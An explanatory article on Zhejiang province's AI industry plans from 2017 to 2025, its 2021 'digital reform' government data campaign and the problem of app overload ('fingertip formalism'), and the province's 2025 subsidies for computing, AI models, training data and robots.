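# Zhejiang's AI industry plans and "digital reform" campaign, 2017 to 2025

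## What did Zhejiang plan for AI in 2017?

Zhejiang is a province on China's east coast, just south of Shanghai. Its capital, Hangzhou, is home to the e-commerce and cloud-computing company Alibaba, the AI developer DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree. Between 2017 and 2025, the provincial authorities launched three large AI and data programmes. In December 2017 they issued an AI development plan with goals for 2022. In February 2021 they began a "digital reform" (数字化改革) campaign to reorganise government around shared data. In 2025 they introduced a package of 27 measures to support computing power, AI models and robots.

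Zhejiang has long had a reputation for private business, according to China Daily. *Zhejiang set to unlock gains from digital economy* (Zheng, 2019) described officials counting on Alibaba and many small and medium-sized companies for growth. In 2024, companies based in Hangzhou earned more than 70 per cent of the profits of Zhejiang's AI industry, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang cities accelerate AI development with tailored strategies*. Hangzhou's "AI Town", a business district for AI firms, opened in June 2017, half a year before the provincial plan. The district is part of a 33-kilometre corridor of companies, research institutes and government agencies. The Diplomat's *Should Beijing Get Credit for Incubating DeepSeek* (2025) credits Alibaba with supplying local start-ups with money and technical platforms.

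### How a provincial plan works

Chinese provincial plans usually take their direction from Beijing. The State Council, China's cabinet, completed *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) on 8 July and published it on 20 July. In the covering notice, it instructed every provincial government and ministry to implement the plan carefully. Provinces then write their own plans, with their own numbers and deadlines, and provincial departments and cities turn those into subsidies, building projects and lists of approved firms.

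DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the national targets in three steps. "Core industry" means the businesses that officials count as AI itself, and "related industries" means the wider group that AI is supposed to help grow.

| Year | Core AI industry | Related industries | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan | in step with the advanced countries |
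| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan | major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies lead the world |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan | world-leading overall; China is the main centre of AI innovation |

These figures are for the whole country, and the State Council did not divide them among the provinces. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, explained what local officials were meant to do with them in MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018). The headline objectives take up 530 words in English translation, and the list of tasks that follows takes up 6,704, with items ranging from brain-inspired chips to smart fisheries. Sheehan called the result a "wish list" from which mayors and governors choose what suits their area. They support their choices with subsidies, government purchases or demonstration projects,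 hoping to stand out when the Party decides on promotions. The link to promotions is Sheehan's inference, since the Party does not publish its promotion criteria. He made an exception for AI chips and military work, which Beijing directs more closely, and expected waste and corruption to cost tens of billions of dollars.

Later research supports the part about money. Cheng (2025) found that local governments mostly bring AI firms into line with central aims by offering financial support, rather than through the command and control many observers had assumed. The provinces' and cities' share of China's public spending on science and technology also rose from 48 per cent in 2007–2011 to 59 per cent in 2015–2016, according to the Oxford researcher Jeffrey Ding, writing for the British innovation foundation Nesta.

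Shanghai's plan from the same year shows how detailed such a document can be. The industry-policy website 安徽产业网 (2022) reprints it in full in its compilation of local AI policies. The city wanted its key AI industries to exceed 100 billion yuan by 2020, including 30 billion for intelligent driving and 20 billion each for robots, smart hardware, software and chips. The municipal commissions for the economy, science and development were to lead the work together, and the districts were to carry out the projects.

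More than 20 provinces had issued AI policies by the end of 2018. Ding added up the targets in the local plans that gave a figure, and the total was a core AI industry of 429 billion yuan by 2020, nearly three times the State Council's national target. The local plans cannot all have been forecasts. They were partly bids for attention, and Zhejiang set its targets in the same period, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy.

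### The goals for 2022

Zhejiang announced its first AI targets before the national plan was public. On 10 July 2017 Yao Zhiwen, deputy head of the provincial Party committee's organization department, which handles personnel, told a forum in Hangzhou that the province aimed to hire more than 110,000 AI professionals within five years. These would include 50 world-leading experts, 500 scientific entrepreneurs and 1,000 research and development specialists, according to Xinhua's *AI to create over 100,000 jobs in one Chinese province alone* (2017). The report also gives the only target for the industry's size, 50 billion yuan "in three years", which means 2020.

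The order of events fits Ding's observation that some local governments, including Hangzhou's, had AI policies before the central government acted. But provincial officials may well have known what was in the national document, which the State Council had finished two days before.

The formal provincial plan followed in December. Zhejiang was to build five research and development platforms and have 500 leading entrepreneurs, 1,000 high-calibre researchers and 10,000 engineering technicians by 2022, according to China Daily's *Ningbo's AI industry highlighted in provincial plan* (2017).

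The July and December numbers almost certainly describe one talent scheme. Both lists have 500 entrepreneurs and 1,000 researchers, and five years from July 2017 is 2022. The July list also includes the 50 top experts and the total of 110,000, while the December list adds the 10,000 engineers. The named groups total 11,550 people, which leaves roughly 100,000 undescribed, presumably workers with more ordinary skills.

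Yao, however, spoke of people the province would *hire*, which suggests newcomers. According to the December version, there *will be* that many entrepreneurs and engineers in Zhejiang by 2022, which could include people already working at Alibaba.

The plan placed its two main clusters in Hangzhou and Ningbo, a port city and manufacturing centre. Ningbo was to combine AI with high-end manufacturing. China Daily named three sites for this: the city's national high-tech zone, a "town" for intelligent vehicles in Ninghai and a base for smart chips in Beilun. They were to produce a wider range of intelligent devices and robots, products close to what Ningbo's factories already made. The newspaper reported no sums for these technologies of the kind Shanghai had set.

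Hangzhou had the software companies and the research. Its main new institution was Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that the provincial government set up with Zhejiang University and Alibaba. The lab later opened AI platforms for outside users.

The funding Yao announced was small relative to the province's ambitions. The province would create a development fund of 1 billion yuan (147 million dollars at the time) and an investment fund of 50 million yuan, both to support AI professionals and start-ups. Together, the funds came to about 9,500 yuan (1,400 dollars) for each of the 110,000 people, so companies and universities would have to pay for most of the hiring, with public money reserved for a few. Xinhua wrote that no other local government was offering such lucrative incentives, but by February 2018 Sheehan cited a single development zone in Nanjing that was putting 8 billion yuan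 into an AI venture fund.

An announced fund is also weak evidence of money spent. Ding cites an analysis of local financing for "Made in China 2025", an earlier national programme for advanced manufacturing. It found that local authorities tended to overstate how much they had collected and often paid out far less than they had pledged.

### The action plans that followed

In February 2019, the provincial departments for economy and information technology and for science and technology released an action plan running to 2022, turning the general plan into work for particular offices. By then, the economy and information technology department had an "AI office" headed by Li Yongwei.

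The new targets were mostly about factories. Xinhua's *Zhejiang to cultivate 100 model enterprises on AI applications* (2019) lists more than 100 model enterprises, 500 pilot projects in smart manufacturing, 100 intelligent plants and 150,000 industrial robots in service by 2022. A model enterprise was a firm that had combined AI with traditional manufacturing and met certain thresholds, including raising labour productivity by over 20 per cent and cutting design time by over 20 per cent. Li reasoned that such firms would set an example for the industrial clusters around them.

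The emphasis fits a pattern that MacroPolo's *National Goals, Local Implementation* found across China. The State Council had asked for both fundamental research and commercial use, but local projects concentrated heavily on commercial use. That is a sensible choice for an official with a three-year deadline, because a province can buy robots in that time but can't count on a breakthrough in machine learning.

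The same action plan also had less specific goals. By 2022, Zhejiang was to make "remarkable progress" in key technologies and basic research, gain a leading role in China's core AI technologies and become a national demonstration zone for the industry, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang province reveals plan to further develop AI industry* (2019).

Officials also wanted the digital economy, a far broader category than AI, to reach 4 trillion yuan and more than 55 per cent of the province's output by 2022, Zheng reported. A separate action plan covered City Brain, a system that uses data and AI to help run a city, which Alibaba's cloud business had started in Hangzhou in 2017. Every city, county and district in Zhejiang was to have a connected City Brain platform by 2022, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang to accelerate construction and application of City Brain system*. The project foreshadowed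 the digital reform campaign of 2021. The central government named Hangzhou and the rural county of Deqing as national pilot zones for AI, and each produced its own policy document.

### Which goals could be checked

The robot target is the easiest of them to check. It has a number, a date and a unit that most people would count in the same way. It also has a starting point, since China Daily's *AI technologies empower Zhejiang manufacturers* (2020) put the stock at 89,000 robots in the summer of 2020. The City Brain goal is nearly as easy to check because a county either has a platform or does not, although a platform can exist without being used much.

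The model enterprises, pilot projects and intelligent plants are easy to count but are weaker evidence, because the departments that set these targets also award the titles and can reach 100 or 500 by naming enough firms. The 20 per cent thresholds would make the model enterprises a real test if somebody published before-and-after figures for each firm.

A later claim that the talent goals had been met would be hard to confirm or refute, because no statistical office counts "leading entrepreneurs" or "high-calibre researchers", and the two reports do not specify whether people already in the province qualify. The total of 110,000 could in principle be checked against employment statistics, but only once someone has decided which jobs are AI jobs. "Remarkable progress" and "a leading role" cannot be checked at all.

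The 50-billion-yuan goal, a third of the national target for 2020, is hard to interpret because it is unclear which revenue counts. China Daily's figures for the end of 2019 show 482 AI companies in Zhejiang with combined revenue of 64.5 billion yuan, up 15.93 per cent in a year, which implies about 55.6 billion in 2018. By that measure, the province had passed its goal two years early. But Xinhua put the core AI industry of all China at 68.6 billion yuan in 2018. Zhejiang would then have had four-fifths of the national industry, at a time when studies ranked it fourth in AI competitiveness, behind Beijing, Guangdong and Shanghai. The two figures must measure different things. The provincial one probably includes all revenue of any company on the AI list, even from other business.

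Revenue for 2021 was 388.74 billion yuan, up 30.96 per cent, according to China Daily's *2022 Zhejiang Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Report released* (2022). That puts 2020 revenue at about 297 billion yuan, more than four times the 2019 figure. An industry of this size is very unlikely to grow that fast in a year, so the count most likely changed again, to a wider definition of the industry. The later totals are therefore not directly comparable with the 2017 goal.

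The national plan did not offer a better model either. The OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, an entry in its AI policy database last updated in April 2023, lists the budget as "Don't know" and has "No" under "Evaluated".

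## What was the digital reform campaign, and how did it work?

On 18 February 2021, the first working day after the Lunar New Year holiday, the Zhejiang Party committee launched the digital reform campaign at a conference that city and county officials joined by video. In his speech, Yuan Jiajun, the provincial Party secretary and Zhejiang's most senior official, defined digital reform as using digital technology and "digital thinking" to reshape the province's institutions, organisational structure, procedures and tools. Later documents repeated this definition. The reform was to cover Party leadership as well as economic, political, cultural, social and environmental work. Liu and Yu (2021) reported the speech in *全面推进数字化改革 努力打造“重要窗口”重大标志性成果* for Zhejiang Daily, the provincial Party newspaper.

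The campaign aimed to do more than put forms online. *以数字化撬动大变革* (Wang and Hu, 2022) gives an example from the courts, where one person used to handle the whole enforcement of a judgment, from tracing assets to paying out the money. Under the new system, separate teams search for assets, dispose of them, distribute the proceeds and meet the parties.

Yuan presented the campaign as the next stage of earlier work, especially a programme to let people settle official business in a single visit. At a press conference in Beijing that April, Yuan gave two examples of what Zhejiang had already done. In 2017 it had linked the databases of several major public bodies, cutting the time residents spent applying for services from several days to 24 hours. In 2020 it had designed and launched a COVID-19 health code within a week, according to *Zhejiang to build smart services digital platform* (Yang and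 Ma, 2021).

The province promised results in one year, great changes in two and a "new leap" in five. By the end of 2021, it was to have a first version of its public data platform, with applications in all five areas online and connected from the province down to the counties. Governor Zheng Shanjie, who chaired the conference, wanted clear progress every two months and warned departments against building separate systems, called "chimneys" in Chinese administrative jargon.

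### The "1+5+2" structure

Yuan summed up the work as "1+5+2". The 1 stood for the public data platform, the 5 for the areas in which officials would build applications on it, and the 2 for a body of theory and a body of rules.

In July 2021 the province issued an official dictionary for the campaign, the Zhejiang Administration for Market Regulation's *Vocabulary and definition for digital reform* (2021). Together with China Daily's *Digitization reform*, it gives this picture of the five areas:

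| Area | What the campaign was to change |
|---|---|
| Party and government bodies | How leaders assign major tasks and follow their progress |
| Government | Services for residents and firms, regulation, day-to-day administration |
| Economy | How firms and government use data from production, supply chains and trade |
| Society | Schools, health care, elderly care, housing, transport and other services |
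| Rule of law | Law-making, law enforcement and the courts |

The platform has four layers: infrastructure (such as the government cloud), data, shared software components, and applications. People reach it through two apps. Residents and businesses use Zheliban (浙里办) to apply for services, and officials use Zhezhengding (浙政钉) to exchange messages and work together.

The dictionary also sets out a method for creating applications, called the "V-model". Officials choose a core task, break it into single items, decide which agencies must cooperate on each and list the data they need. The agencies then supply the data, and developers combine the items into a working system. To let one hospital use another's scans, for example, officials would first have to establish which results doctors need, who holds them and who may see them. Most of this work is administrative, so the campaign depended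 as much on departments' willingness to cooperate as on software.

The economic area was the most closely connected to AI. An "industry brain" combines data from companies and government about an industry's supply chains, finance and research. A "factory of the future" uses AI, big data and digital twins (computer models of physical equipment) to reorganise production.

Officials revised the structure. By May 2022 they were calling it "1612", Wang and Hu report. The new digits most likely stand for a sixth area, culture, and a separate system for grass-roots government. The grass-roots system appears by name in a provincial document from July 2022.

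### The digital economy regulation

The Zhejiang Provincial People's Congress Standing Committee passed a regulation to promote the digital economy, *浙江省数字经济促进条例* (2020), on 24 December 2020, before Yuan announced the campaign. It came into force on 1 March 2021, eleven days after the conference. The regulation requires public bodies to share the data they collect in their work, and instructs the province and its main cities to build public data platforms. It also provides for hospitals to share test and scan results. A body that receives shared data may use it only for its own official duties.

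Officials who fail to share data as the rules require can be ordered to correct this and, in serious cases, disciplined. The same penalties apply to falsifying the main statistics on the digital economy. The regulation also protects officials whose experiments go wrong if they followed the official direction of reform, obeyed the law and proper procedure, worked diligently without seeking private gain, and tried to limit the damage. It leaves the details of data sharing to other national and provincial rules.

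### How the orders reached Shaoxing

Shaoxing, a city next to Hangzhou, had its own plan for digital reform and another for the data platform. On 20 April 2021, its data agency divided the year's platform work into 30 tasks for city departments and 25 for districts and counties, with deadlines every two months. The Shaoxing Big Data Development Administration's *关于印发一体化智能化公共数据平台2021年度任务清单的通知* (2021) lists nearly 60 city bodies, including the police, the courts and the tobacco bureau. Departments, districts and counties had to report progress every week.

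One task was to get officials to use Zhezhengding. The target was for at least 50 per cent of its users to be active each day in April, rising to 60 per cent in June, 65 in August, 70 in October and 75 in December. The target for Zheliban was to increase daily users from 34,000 per million residents in April to 57,000 in December.

Departments also had to catalogue all the data they held, correct at least 98 per cent of reported errors on time, and meet 70 per cent of requests for data needed within minutes. Each district and county was to open at least 20 new datasets to the public during the year.

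The data targets at least describe something another office could use. The app target is much weaker, because an official who only opens and closes Zhezhengding each morning may count as an active user. Shaoxing also told its districts and counties to merge or improve little-used apps, so the city already knew in April 2021 that it had too many of them.

### What officials said the campaign achieved

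The best-known result is a national ranking by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Its *数字中国发展报告（2021年）* (2022) assessed 31 provincial-level regions and ranked Zhejiang first, ahead of Beijing and Shanghai. China Daily's *Digital China Construction Development Report released, Zhejiang ranks first* reports that the regulator specifically praised digital reform.

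The regulator assessed infrastructure, technological innovation, the digital economy, digital government, digital society, network security and the general environment for development. Several of these depend heavily on companies and on investment from before 2021. Zhejiang already had Alibaba and had worked on online services for years, so its first place shows that the province was advanced, but is weak evidence of what ten months of digital reform had added.

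At a news conference on 29 August 2021, the province reported 36 smart-manufacturing clusters and 33 "factories of the future", a title that the authorities award, like "model enterprise" in the 2019 action plan. China Daily's *Zhejiang highlights achievements in digitization reform* also reports that the value added by high-tech industries grew 22.7 per cent in the first half of the year. This growth is weak evidence of the campaign's effect, because the campaign was just starting and the comparison is with the first half of 2020, when the pandemic had closed many factories.

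By January 2022, hospitals in Hangzhou had recognised and shared one another's test results 226,000 times, saving patients and the public health insurance funds 12.37 million yuan, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's first digital achievement exhibition opens in Zhejiang* (2022). That is about 55 yuan per shared result, a plausible price for a simple test and a useful saving for a patient who avoids a second blood test or X-ray. Spread across the city's population of about 12 million, the total is roughly one yuan per person. The city published the figure to promote an exhibition of the campaign's achievements and did not explain how it calculated the saving.

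A more independent source, *Digitalization of Government Services for a Better Business Environment in China* (2024), is also favourable. This case study of Zhejiang's online service platform found that the province's reforms had improved administrative efficiency, user experience and the business environment. But much of that work began before 2021, so Yuan's campaign was responsible for only part of it.

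### "Fingertip formalism"

In Chinese politics, "formalism" means going through the motions of a task without achieving its purpose. "Fingertip formalism" (指尖上的形式主义) is formalism on a phone. Local officials have to log in to many apps, enter the same data several times, upload photographs as proof of attendance, and answer frequent messages in work groups. China Media Project's *Fingertip Formalism* (2024) traces the problem to campaigns in which leaders announce a slogan and each locality carries it out in its own way.

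On 18 December 2023, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body that oversees the internet regulator, issued an order against the practice. Its *关于防治“指尖上的形式主义”的若干意见* (2023) forbids officials to set target rates for installing or using government apps or to make people log in regularly. It also restricts check-ins, points and rankings, and requires the closure of apps that few people use. The commission allowed one to two years to solve the worst problems and three to five to make the controls permanent.

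Shaoxing's target of 75 per cent daily use would almost certainly have broken the new rule on usage rates. The target was in keeping with the campaign when officials set it in 2021, but less than three years later this kind of target had become an example of bad administration.

The order covers the whole country, so it does not by itself prove that Zhejiang had a serious problem. *专项整治治理基层数字形式主义何以有效* (Zhang, Gan and Guo, 2025) provides better evidence from a county-level city in Zhejiang, anonymised as "City A". The city had taken on many digital reform projects, and many of its departments had developed their own apps. The researchers visited several times, interviewed officials from the city level down to the villages, read internal documents and made shorter visits to three neighbouring counties and cities.

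In January 2023, City A's own government offices had 218 apps, 63 of which affected townships and villages. Before the clean-up, every township had someone to look after the accounts and passwords. One app required people on low-income benefits to log in every month and confirm their identity by face recognition. Many were too ill or disabled to use a smartphone, so village officials did it for them. Other apps set a minimum number of problems that staff had to find and fix each month. One township official described safety inspectors kicking cigarette ends towards each other inside a factory so they could report them. Others stuck illegal advertisements on lamp posts, photographed them and then took them down.

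Governor Zheng had warned against this in February 2021, but the warning alone was not enough to change departments' incentives. The campaign rewarded them for producing new applications, so a department that shared a system with others had less new work to report.

Zhejiang began its own clean-up in February 2023, ten months before the national order. This came after the province's discipline commission, the Party body that investigates officials, received a survey of one district in City A. By the end of July, City A had cut its apps from 218 to 105, and those affecting townships and villages from 63 to 18. The city approved 89 new projects in 2022, 78 in 2023 and 37 in 2024.

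In June 2023, while the clean-up was still under way, City A's discipline commission asked the heads of the city's 580 villages and neighbourhoods what had changed, and 94.5 per cent of those who answered said their workload had clearly fallen. That share is probably too high, because the commission had helped run the clean-up and has the power to punish officials. Zhang and colleagues could not conduct their own large survey. The app counts are more reliable, although merging two apps reduces the count without necessarily reducing the work.

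### Did shared data save work?

Officials respond to this kind of criticism by saying that shared data reduces form-filling. Hangzhou said in January 2022 that 96 digital report forms used frequently by 18 departments saved grass-roots staff seven hours a week. The 2023 order relies on the same sound principle, that local staff should report each item once, on a single form, and departments should then share it.

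City A estimated that its grass-roots officials spent two hours a day on government apps before the clean-up, which reportedly cut the time to one hour. Two hours a day is ten hours in a five-day week, more than the seven that Hangzhou claimed to have saved. The two cities' estimates both come from officials with an interest in the result, and they describe different places, so the comparison is only rough. But they show that the extra work from apps could be as large as the savings from shared data. Both effects were probably real, and which was larger would have depended on the office.

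The police in City A would not share their basic population data with other departments, so village staff still went door to door collecting information the government already had. The regulation had made sharing a legal duty two years earlier, but neither it nor the clean-up solved the problem.

*Neither "Platformization" Nor "Infrastructuralization"* (Yuan and Zhao, 2025) helps to explain why such conflicts persisted. Yuan and Zhao studied the digital reform and Hangzhou's City Brain through interviews and participant observation. Researchers who study technology companies often describe digital platforms as spreading into more and more areas of life ("platformization") or becoming as indispensable as roads or power lines ("infrastructuralization"). Yuan and Zhao argue that neither idea fully describes what happened in Zhejiang.

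They argue that the platforms in Hangzhou grew out of earlier market reforms and were meant to serve them. They also argue that digital data renewed an old conflict between central control and local independence. In their account, the boundary between government and business kept moving, which helped the state, local officials and platform companies avoid open conflict.

The second point fits City A well. A shared platform lets higher levels of government see more of what lower levels are doing, and it takes away some of a department's control over its own records. A police department that keeps its population data to itself, or an office that insists on its own app, is protecting that control. Yuan and Zhao's study is qualitative, so it can explain such behaviour but cannot show how much time or money the campaign saved.

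### What the campaign left for AI policy

On 30 July 2022, the provincial government wrote much of the campaign's technical side into a longer-term programme, *浙江省人民政府关于深化数字政府建设的实施意见* (2022). The programme carries out national guidance on digital government that the State Council had issued earlier that year. It called for digital systems to cover all the core work of government by 2025, from economic management to environmental protection. Its goal for 2035, a modern government and ways of producing, living and governing suited to a digital age, is too vague to check.

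The document describes the next stage as "platform + brain". The platform supplies data, and the "brains" add algorithms, AI models and other reusable tools for a particular field, such as policing or market regulation. A single register lists the government's digital resources, so that an office can find an existing tool before it pays for a new one. When one locality develops something that works, the rest of the province is supposed to share it.

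It also opened a way for companies to use public data. Under the 2021 regulation, an agency may use shared data only for its own duties, so it cannot simply pass the data on to an AI developer. The 2022 document therefore promised rules for "authorised operation", in which the government licenses an organisation to process public data and offer products based on it. The province's 2025 measures on AI training data build on this approach.

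The provincial government put a new leading group for digital government under the existing one for digital reform, and told the province to appoint chief data officers. It promised more public funding and a mix of other sources, but did not say how much. Without a total cost, nobody can say whether savings like those at Hangzhou's hospitals justified the spending.

The campaign probably helped AI most through its less visible results, which were data catalogues, common standards, cloud computing and officials with experience of connecting systems. The industry brains and factories of the future also gave companies places to try AI in production. Data such as tax records, licences and medical results can support AI for public services, lending or health care, but it is of limited help in training a general language model, and much of it is private.

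Yuan left the province in late 2022. By 19 December, Yi Lianhong was Party secretary and presenting the work report at a plenary meeting of the provincial Party committee, according to Hangzhou Normal University's *相关学习资料* (2023). The province's main slogans then changed. For 2023, the People's Bank of China's *《浙江省金融运行报告（2024）》摘要* (2024) lists three "No. 1 projects" and ten "major projects" as the priorities, and digital reform no longer had its own heading.

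The systems and the name remained in use after the change of leader. In 2025 Hangzhou introduced a third version of City Brain with more AI. One of its applications monitors geological surveys to prevent construction accidents and had issued 2,434 warnings across 1,743 projects, according to China Services Info's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance*. The Hangzhou government's *The Art of Governance* (2026) still uses the term "digital reform", applying it to AI assistants that answer routine questions at service centres and robots that help direct traffic.

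The national authorities have since tried to prevent the problems with the apps from recurring with AI. In their guidance on large AI models in government, they tell departments to deploy the models in a coordinated way, according to *数字政府建设发展研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a report by CAICT, a state research institute for information technology.

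## How does the province support computing power, AI models and robots?

The 27 measures that the provincial government published on 20 May 2025 are mostly about companies, whereas digital reform was about the government's own work. The measures offer money for renting AI chips, developing and using models, acquiring training data and deploying robots. They run from 31 May 2025 to the end of 2027, by which time the province wants more than 1 trillion yuan in core AI revenue, according to Jiemian's *Zhejiang targets 1 trillion yuan in AI industry revenue by 2027*.

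The provincial government's *Several Measures to Support the Innovation and Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) caps most of the subsidies but sets no overall budget. The province funds some measures itself, such as research grants and an investment fund. For vouchers and cheap loans, it only "encourages" or "supports" action by localities "with conditions", an official phrase for those that can afford it. The support a company can claim therefore depends heavily on where it is located.

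### Computing power

Large AI models need many specialised chips, which most companies rent from a cloud provider. A computing voucher refunds part of the rent. The provincial measures allow localities to refund up to 30 per cent of a contract for "autonomous" computing, meaning Chinese technology, and up to 10 per cent for other computing. Refunds at the 10 per cent rate are capped at 8 million yuan, but it is unclear from the wording whether the cap also applies to the 30 per cent rate.

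Rui'an, a county-level city in Wenzhou, offers organisations a voucher that refunds 30 per cent of the cost of renting servers with Chinese chips and 10 per cent for servers with foreign chips, according to 温州新闻网's *瑞安“三券”奖补鼓励AI创新* (2026). A service on Chinese chips could therefore charge nearly 29 per cent more than one on foreign chips and still cost the customer the same after the refund. The voucher thus subsidises China's chip industry as well as AI developers.

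The province was more cautious about new data centres. In principle, nobody may build a large one outside the hubs that Beijing has chosen under "East Data, West Computing", a national programme for locating data centres. Local governments and state-owned companies should not invest in small ones either. If a project breaks national policy or the provincial plan, officials are not allowed to register it, connect it to the network or subsidise it. The province probably wanted to keep counties from each building a half-empty computing centre, as departments had each built their own apps.

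Approved projects can get help with loans and electricity. Local governments may pay part of the interest, up to half of China's benchmark long-term lending rate and 10 million yuan a year per company. Computing centres can sign long-term contracts directly with nuclear and renewable power producers. Since August 2024, Hangzhou's own AI package, *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024), has offered interest subsidies of up to 1.5 percentage points on new projects worth at least 50 million yuan. With a 1.5-point subsidy, a company would have to borrow about 667 million yuan to reach the annual limit of 10 million yuan, so the subsidy is aimed at large builders.

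The consultation draft of Zhejiang's economic policy for 2025, *关于推动经济高质量发展的若干政策（2025年版）（征求意见稿）*, called for orderly progress on five ten-thousand-card clusters. The final version kept the draft's support for vouchers but dropped the five clusters. The 27 measures mention clusters of this size and encourage companies to improve the networks that connect the chips, but set no target for how many clusters to build.

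The projects continued after the number was dropped. In August 2025 Jinhua, a city in the centre of the province, issued *金华市推动人工智能创新发展行动方案* (2025), which still planned a ten-thousand-card cluster and set a target of 4,500 PFLOPS of AI computing capacity across the city by 2027. Divided among 10,000 chips, that is 0.45 PFLOPS each, a plausible figure for one AI chip, so the cluster probably accounts for most of the target. Hangzhou's target was more than ten times as large, at 50 EFLOPS by the end of 2025, according to China Daily's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025).

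### What a 20-million-yuan contract earns

Wenzhou, a port city in the south of the province, set out its version of the vouchers in *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025). It copied the provincial rates of 30 and 10 per cent but limited each organisation to 500,000 yuan a year. The table shows the most that a company could receive for a 20-million-yuan computing contract carried out within one year.

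| Rules | Chinese computing | Other computing |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial ceiling | 6 million yuan | 2 million yuan |
| Hangzhou (2024) | 6 million yuan | 4 million yuan |
| Jinhua (2025) | 500,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan |
| Wenzhou (2025) | 500,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan |

In Wenzhou the company gets back 2.5 per cent of what it spent, instead of 30, so the voucher makes little difference to a company this large. The voucher also gives it no incentive to choose Chinese chips, because any contract of 5 million yuan or more earns 500,000 yuan at either rate. The voucher is useful to a small company, which would get 300,000 yuan for a 1 million yuan contract with Chinese computing and 100,000 yuan without.

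Jinhua refunds up to 30 per cent of the cost of computing, whether Chinese or not. The same annual limit of 500,000 yuan applies, or 1 million for companies that train specialised models for ten industries the city considers important.

Hangzhou is far more generous, with an annual limit of 8 million yuan per company. The city can relax this limit for developers of multimodal foundation models, which handle images or sound as well as text. Companies that build services on officially registered models of this kind can get up to 30 per cent. The rate for other computing is 20 per cent, twice the ceiling that the province set the following year.

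The city budgets 250 million yuan a year for computing vouchers, enough to pay the maximum to 31 companies or to cover 30 per cent of about 833 million yuan in contracts. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in computing vouchers, also at up to 30 per cent, and another 300 million for model vouchers, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). Beijing's administrative sub-centre proposed 30 per cent with a limit of 500,000 yuan in *北京城市副中心关于支持“人工智能+”创新发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）*. Such vouchers are common in China, and Zhejiang's give its companies little advantage over those in other rich cities.

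Local governments pay most of the cost. Hangzhou shares it with its districts and counties, and Jinhua with its urban districts. Wenzhou's districts must budget for the vouchers and pay them in full, although the city sets aside an unspecified sum each year to help. In its draft economic policy for 2025, the province promised "some" support but gave no amount.

Wenzhou's and Jinhua's rules apply only to their urban districts, though the surrounding counties may choose to follow them. Rui'an issued its detailed rules in 2026, more than a year after the provincial measures and less than a year and a half before the provincial package expires.

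### AI models and training data

The province offers up to 10 million yuan of its own money per project for research on chips, training software, databases and ways to make AI models run well on Chinese chips. A project led by a provincial "innovation consortium", a group of companies and research institutions, can receive up to 30 million yuan from the province, city and county combined.

Although Jinhua's voucher limit is low, the city will refund up to half the cost of training a model, with a maximum of 20 million yuan per project, twice the province's ordinary research grant. To qualify, the developer must register the model with the authorities, and the model must perform well in independent tests and in use. The city wants models for businesses it already has, such as film-making in Dongyang, wholesale trade in Yiwu and metal goods in Yongkang. Sheehan described this kind of local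 selection in 2018.

The province also planned a group of AI investment funds worth more than 10 billion yuan. Such funds buy stakes in companies and may get their money back, so the sum is not comparable with a grant budget. Two weeks later, Hangzhou announced an AI fund of 100 billion yuan. This is about ten times the province's figure, so it probably includes a lot of money that the city hoped to raise from other investors.

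Model vouchers pay part of the bill for organisations that use other developers' AI. The province caps them at 30 per cent of the contract and 5 million yuan, and Wenzhou lowered the 5 million yuan limit to 500,000. In Rui'an, an organisation can claim for a subscription, a copy of a model on its own computers, or tokens, the small units of text that suppliers charge for. The model must be registered with China's internet regulator. Rui'an's rules include a 10 per cent rate for foreign models, but organisations cannot claim it in practice because no foreign model has been registered.

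Corpus vouchers are the provincial measure that cities have changed most. The province lets localities refund up to 30 per cent of a contract for training data, up to 2 million yuan. Jinhua pays companies that label data and build large collections of it. Wenzhou rewards companies that produce a good dataset and list it on the city's data exchange, and chooses at most five datasets per district each year. Rui'an pays 30 per cent of development costs if a dataset is among the five best sellers on its exchange, and gives 200,000 yuan for a national award or 100,000 for a provincial one.

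Wenzhou and Rui'an therefore subsidise data sellers. This makes sense if the main problem is a shortage of good datasets, but start-ups that need to buy data get no direct help. The high sales requirement also favours datasets that already have customers.

Some of the smaller grants help companies pay to comply with regulations. Hangzhou and Jinhua each pay up to 500,000 yuan towards the evaluations a company needs to register its own generative model. Hangzhou also gives up to ten companies a year between 200,000 and 1 million yuan each for open-source models that are popular or perform well.

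The province also defines talent more clearly than it did in 2017. Under the 2025 measures, a person who earns more than 1 million yuan a year and has over five years of research and development experience can qualify directly as a provincial "leading talent". The thresholds for "young talent" are 500,000 yuan and three years. The province wants to attract more than ten top AI experts and support more than 300 other AI specialists each year. Salary is a crude measure of ability, but officials can verify it, and it depends on what employers will pay rather than on academic titles.

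### Robots and "AI+"

Robot makers need places where they can safely test their machines and put them to work. The 27 measures call for a public testing site for embodied AI, and for state-owned companies and public institutions to open at least 50 sites for its use, including factories, business parks and tourist attractions. A company like Unitree can gain experience and perhaps a first customer at such a site, but the measures do not require the host to buy robots.

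Each year the province can also choose up to ten benchmark projects that put AI to use, in fields from manufacturing to health care, and refund up to 30 per cent of the investment in each, with a limit of 5 million yuan per project. Ten maximum refunds would total 50 million yuan a year, a fifth of Hangzhou's voucher budget, and cities and counties would pay part of that.

China Daily's *Zhejiang releases measures to support AI industry* (2025) reported that consumers can get 15 per cent off smart glasses, home robots and health devices, up to 2,000 yuan per item. The discount reaches that limit at a price of about 13,300 yuan, so buyers get a smaller percentage off expensive robots than off household gadgets.

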